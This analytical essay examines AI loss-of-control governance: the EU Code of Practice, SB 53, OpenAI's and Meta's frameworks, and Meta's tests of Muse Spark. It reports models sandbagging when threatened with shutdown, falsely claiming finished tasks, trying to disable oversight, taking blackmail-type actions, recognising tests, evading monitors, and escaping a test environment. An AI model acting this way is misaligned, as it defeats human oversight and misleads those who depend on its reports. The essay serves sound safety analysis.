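The EU's AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the Code of Practice is a voluntary way of showing that they comply. The Code specifies four risks that every signatory must assess: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. For each, the signatory must define measurable tiers in terms of capability.

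The Preparedness Framework requires a risk to be measurable before OpenAI tracks it, whereas the Code lists the risk first and requires the developer to find a way to measure it. OpenAI's exploratory tiers seem to result from the Code's requirement, since most of what they cover was still under research a year earlier. Nuclear weapons and manipulation also returned to an OpenAI list through the Code. OpenAI had removed persuasion in 2025 for not meeting its criteria, and in 2026 it listed harmful manipulation as a systemic risk while conceding that its approach was at an early stage.

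The Code requires signatories to have a structured process for identifying systemic risks outside the four, such as risks to public health, public security or fundamental rights. Signatories may use acceptance criteria other than tiers if tiers don't suit the risk. The duty is open-ended, so a developer can't defend itself by saying that a risk wasn't on the list. But it would be hard to prove that a search was inadequate unless the developer had missed something obvious.

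California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and to follow it. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework for this purpose, so the exploratory tiers are in the document that carries the legal duty. Under the Act, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and if its cause is on a closed list. Two of the listed causes concern loss of control: a model evading the control of its developer or user, and a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The framework must also address internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight.

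The bar for reporting incidents is lower. A developer must report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, normally within 15 days. It must also report when a model deceives it to subvert the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This second duty applies even when nobody has been harmed, so it is the part of the Act most likely to give officials an early warning.

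SB 53 does not require developers to look for risks beyond its list, however severe. It also covers only "foreseeable and material" risks, a phrase OpenAI repeats in its own definition. A risk nobody has thought of is hardly foreseeable, so the Act applies to it only after it has caused an incident of a listed kind.

Officials don't always keep to the statutory meaning. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta as saying that the break-in at Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". This is an allegation that has not been proven, but by counting 80 incidents Bonta is clearly using the term much more broadly than Meta does.

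### The argument over measurability

Neither Meta nor OpenAI explains at any length why a risk should be measurable before a framework deals with it. Meta comes closest when it gives the purpose of its criteria, which is to keep the framework implementable and its decisions based on evidence. Set out in steps, the argument would be roughly this:

1. A rule should bind a developer only where somebody can test whether the developer complies.
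2. Nobody can test compliance with a rule about a risk that nobody can measure.
3. Therefore rules about unmeasured risks should not bind.

Premise 1 is plausible. If nobody can check a rule, a developer under commercial pressure will tend to conclude that it complies, and a conscientious developer will pay for safeguards that a rival only claims to have. OpenAI's standard for safeguards is hard to check in this way, because an outsider would struggle to show that a safeguard fails to "sufficiently minimize" a risk that nobody has quantified.

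Premise 2 is wrong because checking compliance is different from measuring a risk. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol model. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. By November, OpenAI had also concluded that frontier models should train without live internet access. An auditor could check all of this from logs and network settings without estimating how likely a loss of control is.

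Measurability is a sensible condition for setting thresholds, but a poor one for deciding which risks a framework should cover at all. A threshold is a rule that starts to apply at a certain level, so nobody can apply it without measuring that level. Measurement also helps developers decide how much monitoring to do. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. Without a way to measure the risk, nobody can tell whether that is too much or far too little, or when it would be safe to relax.

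Requiring every risk on the list to be measurable screens out the risks that people understand least. Some of these may be harmless and others may be the worst of all, and the difficulty of measuring them doesn't show which are which. Loss of control poses a further problem because a model that is good at sandbagging or undermining safeguards defeats the measurement, so these capabilities become harder to measure as they become more dangerous. The law limits what a company's staff may study about nuclear weapons, which makes that risk hard to measure regardless of how much a model could help.

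The 2026 incidents give this objection some support, though less than they might seem to. Fifteen months after OpenAI left "undermining safeguards" among its Research Categories, its models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face. But the models used skills covered by cybersecurity, which was a Tracked Category. OpenAI later explained that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run with tools. A longer list of categories might not have closed that gap in monitoring.

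Defenders of the criterion can reply that exclusion is temporary, because a risk stays in OpenAI's Research Categories while people develop tests for it, and periodic review brings it back once the tests exist. Meta's record supports this. Meta added loss of control in the second version of its framework, which it reviews at least once a year using evidence that includes incidents and near misses. It also keeps a list, much like OpenAI's Research Categories, of possible outcomes that need more research before Meta can measure them.

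OpenAI's record is less encouraging. It has apparently not published a new version of the Preparedness Framework since April 2025, so no Research Category has become a Tracked one there. The risks that returned in 2026 did so in a document written to satisfy the law. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that it was unclear whether or when OpenAI would measure the Research Categories, and that the company's promise to publish test results mentions only the Tracked ones. If a review has no deadline and no published results, a risk can stay under research indefinitely.

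An interim rule would make the reply much stronger. OpenAI has one for sandbagging, where it may assume a conservative upper bound on what a model could do if it weren't holding back. The lack of a good measurement then counts against releasing the model, which gives the developer a reason to improve its tests. Similarly, Meta's critical level can extend to novel catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity Meta "cannot adequately characterize or bound with current methods". This is an exception in a framework that otherwise asks for scenarios that can be simulated, and the exception still depends on somebody at Meta recognising that a model has introduced a novel risk.

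### Whether thresholds suit the domain at all

A more sceptical view is that loss of control is too speculative to govern with thresholds, even provisional ones. OpenAI and Google DeepMind lend this view some support by calling parts of their own approaches exploratory. Sceptics argue that developers can't calibrate a threshold because nobody has observed a catastrophic loss of control, so nobody knows what level of capability precedes one. Capability may also be the wrong thing to measure, because much of the risk depends on what a model tends to do. If developers set a threshold anyway, it will look more scientific than it is and may stop harmless models or let dangerous ones through.

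People who accept this can still think developers should act. OpenAI argues that system-level measures such as monitoring after deployment may suit harmful manipulation better than pre-deployment tests, and somebody could argue the same for loss of control. But a model that escapes control may disable the developer's monitoring, which people running an influence campaign usually can't do, though they may hide from it. And if the loss of control is irreversible, discovering it after deployment doesn't help much.

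Some of the relevant capabilities are also less speculative than the catastrophe. Testers can instruct a model to evade a monitor and count how often it succeeds. This doesn't show whether the model would try on its own, but a model that fails when told to try, and isn't holding back, is unlikely to succeed unprompted. A threshold on that success rate would make sense even if the probability of catastrophe remained unknown.

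OpenAI's latest proposal is broader. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, its chief executive and president, want shared standards that limit how far AI may exceed human abilities and require proof of adequate safeguards before a model passes each limit. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts what comes next in a text, together with other evaluations. Perplexity is easy to compute but has no obvious connection to whether people can stop a model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

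However, OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first limit to focus on how well people can monitor the model, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as capability grows. Perplexity would then determine only when a developer has to answer the question. The answer would depend on the state of a control mechanism, which Meta also tries to assess.

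## How Meta assesses loss of control

Meta assesses loss of control by testing whether the mechanisms that keep people in control could fail, rather than working through a list of harms.

In April 2026 Meta published test results for Muse Spark, the model behind its Meta AI assistant. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* also explains how staff chose which mechanisms to test. They sorted the ways of losing control into three groups: oversight erodes gradually, a misaligned model goes undetected, or capabilities advance too quickly. They concluded that many of these paths must get past the same two checks, safety testing before deployment and automated monitoring of the model in use. If both checks work, Meta considers many of the paths to catastrophe "significantly constrained".

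This approach is better suited to unforeseen risks than testing particular attacks, which mostly gives staff information about those attacks. If a model can't do anything substantial without a monitor noticing, staff have a chance of catching a harmful plan that nobody at Meta had thought of.

### Four threat scenarios and a two-stage test

Meta describes two threat scenarios for each mechanism. It tests for them first with a fairly simple capability checkpoint and then, if necessary, with a more realistic enhanced evaluation.

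| Mechanism | Threat scenario | Checkpoint | Enhanced evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation before deployment | New capabilities emerge faster than the developer can test for them | The model consistently completes software tasks that take a professional two hours or more | It does the work of a senior research engineer at Meta, or AI progress accelerates substantially |
| Evaluation before deployment | Behaviour in tests consistently fails to predict behaviour in use | It changes its performance on selected tests when testers try to bring this out | It recognises tests and adapts to appear compliant, without monitors noticing |
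| Monitoring in operation | The model disables or corrupts its monitors | It does a main task and a conflicting side task at once, with little loss on the main task | It identifies the monitors and gets past them undetected |
| Monitoring in operation | The model adapts its behaviour to evade its monitors | The same side-task test | The same evaluation |

The side-task test matters because a model that can't do two conflicting jobs at once would struggle to pursue a hidden aim while appearing to work normally.

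Meta rates a model that meets no checkpoint "moderate or lower" and requires no specific safeguards for it. A model that meets at least one checkpoint goes through the enhanced evaluation. If testers in that evaluation can't rule out with reasonable confidence that the model can evade detection, they assume it can. If the model could contribute substantially to a threat scenario, Meta does more threat modelling and prepares a safety case, a structured argument about whether the system is acceptably safe, to decide whether to rate the model "high" or "critical".

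Meta judges whether AI progress is accelerating by how fast models saturate benchmarks, meaning they score so high that the test no longer separates strong models from stronger ones. To meet this criterion, a model has to saturate benchmarks in several areas, such as mathematics and multi-step computer tasks, within six months of their public release. In each area, it has to do this for at least two of the latest benchmarks released within an 18-month period.

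Outsiders can check this, since the benchmarks are public. But it would give a slow warning if development outpaced testing, because staff have to wait for the pattern to appear twice in each of several areas. And if benchmark writers respond to rapid progress by setting much harder problems, saturation will take longer even though progress hasn't slowed.

Meta also measures propensities. It gives two example limits, at least 40% on the MASK benchmark and at most 50% on the Agentic Misalignment benchmark. These limits apply once a model reaches checkpoint capabilities, such as completing two-hour software tasks "in most cases".

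MASK measures whether a model stays honest when it has an incentive to say something false. Testers compare its answers with those it gives when it has no such incentive. If the answers contradict each other, the model was probably lying rather than ignorant of the truth. The score is the percentage of cases in which the model's answers stay consistent with its beliefs.

In Agentic Misalignment, the model handles email at a simulated company. It learns that its goal conflicts with the company's plans, or that someone intends to replace it or restrict its autonomy. The 234 test cases involve blackmail, corporate espionage or lethal actions, and are designed so that the model has no ethical way to protect its goal. The score is the percentage of cases in which the model recognises that an action is harmful and takes it anyway.

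Both limits are lenient. A model could go against its own beliefs in 60% of the MASK cases and still pass. Meta doesn't explain why it chose 40% and 50%, and says it may revise them.

### How demanding a two-hour task is

Leading models had already passed the two-hour mark when Meta adopted it. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. A later correction lowered METR's values for recent models by up to a fifth, which would still leave GPT-5 at nearly three hours. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. By May, it had put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what its tasks can reliably measure.

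The comparison isn't exact, because METR's standard is success half the time and Meta's checkpoint requires "consistent" success, which a model achieves only on shorter tasks. Meta doesn't say what success rate counts as consistent. However, its wording for the propensity limits, "in most cases", is close to METR's standard.

If every leading model clears the checkpoint, it no longer screens any of them out, and the rating depends on the enhanced evaluation, whose criteria are vaguer. Two testers could easily disagree about whether a model does the work of a senior research engineer or evades detection with "high consistency".

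### From "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations"

The version of the framework that introduced these tests also changed what Meta does when it rates a model's risk as high or critical. It replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" for critical-risk models and "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk ones. According to Meta's change log, the company can now proceed at every level once it has shown that safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

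Meta also made the upper levels easier to reach. It used to ask mainly whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning that the model was the essential factor. Now a model usually qualifies if it would "substantially contribute", meaning that it is a material factor. More models should therefore be rated high or critical, but those ratings now have milder consequences. I expect people who want Meta to intervene early to welcome the lower threshold, but people who want a fixed limit on what the company will do to dislike the milder consequences.

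Meta's framework is unclear about how far it still requires a halt in development. Under the table of thresholds, risk need only be "acceptable", but the explanatory text requires safeguards that reduce it to moderate or lower. Meta also concedes there that securing the model's weights tightly enough is incompatible with active development. On the stricter reading, development would still pause until the safeguards worked. For loss of control, Meta would struggle to know when to end the pause, because it would have to validate the safeguards on a model that might be misleading its testers.

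### What Muse Spark scored

Meta rated Muse Spark "moderate or lower" for loss of control. It tested the model alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Test | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Meta's limit or reference level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-Bench (machine learning engineering) | 15.8 | 18.6 | 52.0 | 40.7 | 60 |
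| SHADE-Arena (main and hidden side task, monitored) | 8.8 | 0.8 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 60 |
| MASK (higher is better) | 89.1 | 90.3 | 83.4 | 44.1 | At least 40 |
| Agentic Misalignment (lower is better) | 47.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 51.4 | At most 50 |

The two 60% levels are reference points and don't automatically determine the rating. Meta suspects that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorized winning solutions to some MLE-Bench tasks, so their scores there may be too high.

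Meta tested whether Muse Spark could speed up AI research. The model solved 42.9% of a set of software problems that take a professional more than an hour, below the reference level of about 50%. These problems are a fair substitute for two-hour tasks because a model that fails most one-hour tasks is unlikely to complete two-hour ones consistently. On a benchmark of 20 research tasks, Muse Spark beat the best published human result on five, though not reliably.

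When testers told Muse Spark to do badly on chemical and biological questions, its accuracy on them fell by about 32 percentage points, while its general knowledge score barely changed. Going by the framework's wording, this seems to meet the checkpoint for selective performance. But a simple monitor caught more than 90% of the cases where the model successfully underperformed, with a false alarm rate below 5%.

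Meta also told the model that showing too much biological knowledge could lead to restrictions or shutdown, without asking it to underperform. Average accuracy fell by two to four points, and the drop was statistically significant on two of six datasets. Under the strongest pressure, the model's written reasoning included deliberation about hiding or limiting its abilities in 15.2% of cases. Meta called this "emerging evidence of self-directed sandbagging", but judged that the risk was contained because the model showed almost no such behaviour in the ordinary tests.

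SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can get past a monitor while completing a main task and a hidden side task. Muse Spark completed both tasks in 36.2% of runs without a monitor and in 8.8% with one. When the monitor could also read the model's reasoning, the figure fell below 2%. These are good results, but Meta's reference level is strangely high. Meta treats any rate below 60% under monitoring as a sign that monitoring constrains the model effectively, even though a model at 59% would get past the monitor in more than half of its runs.

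Meta's reassurance rests partly on a weakness in Muse Spark that may not last. On MLE-Bench, the model submitted its work after about four hours on average, although it had 24. In SHADE-Arena, it often finished the side task and submitted at once, abandoning the main task. Meta interprets both results as limits on what the model can do, but they could also mean that it stops too early, which better instructions or further training might fix.

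Apollo Research, which tested Muse Spark for Meta, found more worrying tendencies. The model acted covertly in 8% of cases on average, and in 30% of cases involving impossible coding tasks, which it falsely claimed to have finished. Given a strong incentive, it also tried to disable oversight at what Meta calls "significant rates". Meta gave these results limited weight because the scenarios were artificial and lacked realistic monitoring. That is a fair reason not to treat the rates as forecasts, but it also applies to much of the reassuring evidence.

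### A margin of 2.3 points

Muse Spark's 47.7% on Agentic Misalignment was 2.3 points below the limit, the equivalent of about five of the 234 test cases. Meta gives a 95% confidence interval of 42.8% to 52.5%, so the limit lies inside the range that sampling error alone could explain. The interval extends about 4.85 points on each side, which implies:

standard error ≈ 4.85 / 1.96 ≈ 2.5 points

distance to the limit ≈ 2.3 / 2.5 ≈ 0.9 standard errors

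If the errors are roughly normal and nothing else is known about Muse Spark, there is about an 18% chance that its true rate on scenarios like these is above 50%. The result is probably a pass, but only barely worth calling one. Meta says its risk assessments aim for an upper bound, but Muse Spark would have failed if Meta had compared the upper end of the interval with the limit.

Failing might not have changed the rating. Muse Spark did not meet the two checkpoints that Meta gives as examples of when the limits apply, though it seems to have met the one for selective performance. Meta also noted that Meta AI did not yet use the model as an autonomous agent, so nobody could encounter this behaviour there.

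The sampling error is also the smaller problem. Two competing models took no harmful actions, so a score near 50% was far from the best developers could achieve. The interval covers only the choice of test cases and the variation between runs, not the possibility that a model behaves differently when it believes the situation is real.

### Apollo Research's finding on evaluation awareness

Muse Spark showed the highest rate of evaluation awareness that Apollo had observed in any model. It often identified scenarios as "alignment tests", named organisations such as Apollo, and reasoned that it should behave well because it was being tested. Apollo warned that this made it hard to tell good behaviour from an attempt to do well in the test.

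Meta then compared runs in which the model's reasoning mentioned a possible test with runs in which it didn't. It reported a statistically significant effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or affected the decision to launch. In all three, the model did better in the runs that mentioned a test. For example, it declined to answer unanswerable questions in 82% of those runs and 57% of the others.

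The figure of 3 in 20 makes the effect look rarer than the evidence supports. Meta's detailed analysis refers to ten evaluations and its table lists nine, so the twenty apparently include evaluations in which the model showed no awareness. Some comparisons also had almost no chance of detecting an effect. In the test of sycophancy (undue agreement with the user), only three of 1,319 runs showed awareness. The model was sycophantic in all three, compared with 58% of the other runs, but even that difference wasn't statistically significant.

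The table omits MASK and Agentic Misalignment, the two benchmarks with limits for loss of control. In a separate test, Meta asked Muse Spark directly whether tasks were evaluations, and it answered yes for 66% of the loss of control tasks, more than in any other domain. All of those tasks were evaluations, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. The result shows that the model can recognize evaluations, but not that it can distinguish them from real use.

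The model's output included suspicion that it was being tested in 17.6% of runs on public benchmarks and 1.0% of runs on Meta's unpublished ones. Its training data may have included material about the public benchmarks, or the unpublished ones may be more realistic. Either way, unpublished tests look like a better basis for limits, but Meta set its two example limits on public benchmarks.

Meta acknowledges that its comparison can't establish cause and effect, and that a model may suspect it is being tested without writing that down. Meta's conclusion that awareness of being tested had a limited effect is reasonable for the evaluations it analysed, but doesn't extend to Apollo's scenarios, where that awareness was strongest.

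### Muse Spark 1.1

The model had previously been confined to a chat assistant, but by July 2026 Meta was offering a new version to outside developers, who could build agents with it. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gives a harmful action rate of 1.1% on the Agentic Misalignment evaluation, down from 47.7%, and a MASK score of 95.7%. Meta again rated the model "moderate or lower" for loss of control.

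The improvement is large, but the model voiced awareness of being tested in about 79% of the Agentic Misalignment runs. Meta found a significant difference between aware and unaware runs, and gives a harmful action rate of about 4% for the aware ones. If these figures come from the same runs, they are inconsistent, because harmful actions in the aware runs alone would account for about 3.2% of all runs, well above the overall rate of 1.1%. The figures would be consistent if the 4% belonged to the unaware runs. The model would then have behaved worse when it didn't mention a test, but still far better than its predecessor. That would be real progress, unless the model often suspected a test without writing it down.

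The new version's capabilities, however, had increased. In April, Meta had given Muse Spark's limited awareness of its surroundings as one reason for the low rating. On the same benchmark, the average success rate rose from 29.3% to 55.1%, about level with competing models. The new version was also better at doing a main and a side task together, which suggests that the earlier weakness was indeed temporary. With a monitor that could read its reasoning, it completed both tasks in 6.8% of runs, compared with less than 2% before, though the two set-ups may not match. These results are all still below Meta's reference levels, but the low rating now depends less on the model's limited capabilities and more on its good behaviour in tests, which it often recognises as tests.

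In September, Meta launched a consumer agent, also called Muse, that soon passed 10 million downloads. *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, describes internal posts in which employees reported unwanted actions, such as messages about bank balances that weren't theirs. One employee found that the agent could read notifications on Android phones by default. Meta called the examples isolated incidents, attributed many of them to hallucination, and said that the agent can access other apps only with users' explicit permission. None of this meets Meta's definition of loss of control, but the benchmarks above test the model, so they would not reveal a default permission in the product.

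### Whether every serious path passes through these mechanisms

Meta claims only that "many" paths to loss of control pass through the failure of the same few mechanisms. Showing that a model can't defeat those mechanisms would put a limit on the whole risk, including the parts nobody has imagined, if every path passed through them. Otherwise, the tests don't cover the remaining paths, and nobody knows how much risk those paths carry.

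Some serious paths to loss of control don't seem to require evaluation or monitoring to fail. Meta defines loss of control in terms of people directing, modifying, containing and shutting down AI systems, while evaluation and monitoring are ways of finding out what a system is like or what it is doing. If a monitor raises the alarm at once but the model has already copied itself to computers that staff can't reach, people have lost control even though the monitoring worked. People also lose control if thieves steal the weights of a model that Meta evaluated correctly, or if an organisation can see that its AI system is making bad decisions but can no longer operate without it.

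A mechanism can also fail even if the model does nothing to undermine it. Meta tested whether Muse Spark could undermine monitoring "independent of the current state of monitoring systems" at the company. This makes the result easier to compare between models, but it doesn't account for monitoring that nobody has switched on, as in OpenAI's monitoring gap in July 2026.

Meta's reasoning about sabotage also has a gap. Meta treats disabling a monitor as a special case of evading one, and concludes that a model that can't act covertly can neither evade nor disable a monitor. But a model could disable a monitor openly and succeed if nobody reacted in time. Apollo found that Muse Spark sometimes tried to disable oversight, so this objection isn't only theoretical, although Apollo's test didn't show that the model could succeed against realistic defences.

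Even where a path does require both mechanisms to fail, they may fail together:

P(both fail) = P(evaluation fails) × P(monitoring fails, given that evaluation has failed)

Suppose the evaluation and the monitors each fail one time in 20. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in 400. But a model that can tell when people are watching, and adjust its behaviour, could use the same skill against both. If it defeated the monitors whenever it defeated the evaluation, both would fail one time in 20.

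Meta never claimed that its assessment was complete. It lists containment and people's capacity for oversight as further mechanisms to assess once the methods are mature enough, and adding them would close several of these gaps. Assessing whether a model could defeat evaluation and monitoring is also worthwhile, even if loss of control could happen in other ways. But "moderate or lower" shouldn't be treated as a rating of loss of control as a whole, because it mainly reflects whether the model could defeat those two safeguards.

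Outsiders can't easily check how many paths Meta means by "many", because it describes three groups of paths without listing the paths in them. They could start with the 40 published scenarios that Stix and colleagues collected, and work out whether each would require evaluation or monitoring to fail. Any scenario that required neither failure would be a gap that Meta could then test for. This exercise would still miss scenarios that nobody has written down.

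## Unknown unknowns and other kinds of ignorance

"Unknown unknown" usually means a risk that nobody has written down. People also use the phrase for risks that are hard to measure or that somebody decided to leave out, and a developer should respond to those quite differently.

The differences are easy to see in the definition that two risk consultants, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), gave in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? The answers form a list of triplets,

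R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)},

where each s is a scenario, p is its probability and x is the damage. Strictly defined, an unknown unknown is a scenario that is missing from the list at a given time because neither the assessor nor anyone the assessor could have consulted has thought of it. It has no p at all, which is different from having a very uncertain one. In the total, however, it counts as zero, since nobody adds anything for a row that isn't there.

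People often confuse unknown unknowns with the other kinds of ignorance in this table.

| Kind of ignorance | The assessor's list | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain probability | Has the scenario, with a wide range for p | How often a model evades a monitor, judged from a few dozen runs | More data |
| No accepted measure | Has the scenario, with p left blank | Gradual loss of human oversight, which Meta can't yet test for | Better methods, and a cautious assumption until they exist |
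| Known to others | Lacks the scenario, though somebody else knows of it | A hole in a test environment that an outside researcher has found but not reported | Asking people, and making it easy for them to report |
| Set aside by choice | Lacks the scenario because the assessor removed or rejected it | Persuasion, which OpenAI dropped from its Preparedness Framework in 2025 | Reviewing the decision |
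| Unknown unknown | Lacks the scenario, and nobody within reach could supply it | None, because naming one would put it on somebody's list | Searching for new risks, and safeguards that don't depend on the cause |

Kaplan and Garrick give a good example of a risk known to others. Some people in Los Angeles put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. He would have said that reaching inside was safe, and the people who knew about the snake would have disagreed. Hearing from someone who knew would have helped him more than thinking harder about the risks of mailboxes.

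A developer that excludes a risk because testing for it is expensive may later be tempted to call any resulting harm unforeseeable. A dated record of the risks it considered and rejected would make that claim easy to check.

### Parameter, model and completeness uncertainty

Nuclear engineers have a more detailed vocabulary for kinds of ignorance. They use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which traces how equipment failures and human errors could combine to cause an accident, such as damage to the reactor core, and estimates how often that would happen. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), a guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), separates the randomness of events from gaps in the analyst's knowledge, then divides the gaps into three types.

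Parameter uncertainty concerns the numbers that go into the analysis, such as how often a component fails. Analysts describe each number with a probability distribution and carry that distribution through the calculation. Model uncertainty arises when something can be represented in several ways and none is clearly right. For example, experts may disagree about how a coolant pump's seals behave once cooling stops. Analysts usually pick one assumption and check how much the result changes under another.

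Completeness uncertainty concerns whatever the analysis leaves out. Some omissions are known. For example, a nuclear plant's analysts may not have modelled earthquakes, accidents during shutdown, or the effects of ageing, which there is no agreed way to model. They can extend the model to cover these, or do a bounding analysis, which uses pessimistic assumptions to show that the missing part couldn't matter much.

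Neither remedy works for a failure nobody has recognised, because there is nothing to model or bound. Drouin and colleagues conclude that no analysis, probabilistic or not, can deal with these failures. They leave such failures to defence in depth (several layers of protection, so that one failure isn't enough to cause an accident), safety margins, and monitoring of the plant's performance.

All three types appear in Meta's assessment of Muse Spark. The confidence interval around its Agentic Misalignment score expresses parameter uncertainty. There is model uncertainty about whether behaviour in a test predicts behaviour in use, and more test runs of the same kind would not resolve it. Containment failure, which Meta lists but doesn't yet assess, is a known omission, so Meta could try to bound it before a mature test exists.

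After the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400), critics of nuclear power stressed that a risk analysis could omit unknown scenarios. According to an NRC history, the study's executive summary presented very low accident probabilities with more assurance than the limited data allowed. An outside review that began in 1977 praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". Kaplan and Garrick paraphrase critics as also saying that the list of possible scenarios is infinite and any analysis is finite, so they will never trust the result, however careful the work.

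Their remedy is to add a row to the list, an "other" category for everything nobody has thought of. This forces the analyst to consider how probable that category is and what evidence there is. The analyst always has at least one piece of evidence, which is that nothing in the category has happened yet, or it would already have its own row. This is much stronger evidence of a low probability for a reactor design that has run for decades than for an AI model that is a few weeks old.

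A list of scenarios doesn't have to be complete to be useful. *Scenario comprehensiveness in risk analysis* (Tosoni, Salo and Zio, 2019) calls a set of scenarios comprehensive when the remaining uncertainty is small enough to let analysts judge whether the system is safe. A rough list may be good enough for a system with large safety margins, while a system close to its safety limit needs a much better one.

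### Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty

Writers often equate unknown unknowns with what the economist Frank Knight called uncertainty. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they can't. He distinguished three situations. With dice, anyone can work out the chances by reasoning. With fire insurance, insurers learn the chances from the record of many similar buildings. But Knight thought that a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has only an estimate, because such decisions are too unlike one another to form a useful group.

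Knight's manufacturer knows that the expansion might fail but lacks a sound basis for estimating the probability, so his problem belongs in the "no accepted measure" row of the table. Knight barely discusses unknown unknowns. He mentions, "for completeness", events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgement.

Knight would probably have disliked the "other" row, because he thought it meaningless to speak of an objective probability that a judgement is correct. Kaplan and Garrick define probability as a degree of belief, and argue that people with too little data have nothing else to use. The dispute is partly about terminology, since Knight accepts that people form such estimates and act on them. But his worry also matters in practice, because if one assessor gives the "other" row a probability of one in a thousand and another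 gives it one in a million, neither has a group of similar cases to show that the other is wrong.

### Adding possibilities to the list

Decision theorists study a related problem called unawareness. Conditionalisation, the standard rule for learning, specifies how people should shift probability between possibilities they already have in mind when they discover that one of them is true. It does not specify how they should revise their probabilities when they realise they had overlooked a possibility.

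In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson describe two ways a list of possibilities can grow. Refinement splits existing possibilities into finer ones, as when somebody who expects tonight's film to be either French or German realises that the language could also be easy or difficult to follow. Expansion adds a new possibility, as when somebody who expects a thriller or a comedy realises that the film could be a drama.

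In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2013) proposed keeping the ratios between the old probabilities the same in both cases. Suppose a developer's staff see two explanations for a good test result, and give 80% to the model being well behaved and 20% to the test being faulty. They then think of a third explanation, that the model recognised the test, and give it 25%. Under the rule, the old explanations share the remaining 75% at the same four-to-one ratio, so they get 60% and 15%.

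Whether that is reasonable depends on what the staff meant by "well behaved". If they meant only that the model behaved well during the test, the original 80% already included the new explanation. The probability of a faulty test should then stay at 20%, leaving 55% for a model that is well behaved in general. Steele and Stefánsson reject the rule as a general requirement of rationality for a similar reason. Becoming aware of something new can change how people understand the old possibilities, so there may be no clear set of old beliefs to leave unchanged.

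Karni and Vierø (2016) later modeled people who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine. Such people can have a belief about how likely a discovery is and attach a value to consequences they can't describe. Planning for unknown unknowns is therefore coherent, but how to arrive at those probabilities and values is a separate problem.

### When the analysis itself may be wrong

The most useful arithmetic comes from three researchers at Oxford, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*. When an analyst reports that the probability of a catastrophe is one in a million, that figure holds only if the analyst's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the argument being sound. Then

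P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the stated risk is 1 in 1,000,000, there is a 1 in 100 chance that the analysis is flawed, and the risk is 1 in 1,000 if it is:

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00000099 + 0.00001 ≈ 11 in 1,000,000.

The result is eleven times the stated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about ten to one that the analysis had been wrong. Reducing the stated risk a thousandfold, to one in a billion, would lower the total only from about 11 in a million to about 10 in a million.

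The answer depends heavily on two numbers that nobody knows well. This table gives the resulting risk per million for a fixed stated risk of 1 in a million.

| Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed: 1 in 10,000 | Risk if flawed: 1 in 1,000 | Risk if flawed: 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 | 2 | 11 |
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 11 | 101 |
| 1 in 10 | 11 | 101 | 1,001 |

Retraction rates give some evidence of how likely a scientific argument is to be flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that biomedical journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if they all received the scrutiny that the top ones get. They treat this as a lower bound on the rate of flawed papers, since many errors never lead to a retraction. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large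 Hadron Collider, spoke at Oxford of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is nearly reliable enough to support such a number on its own.

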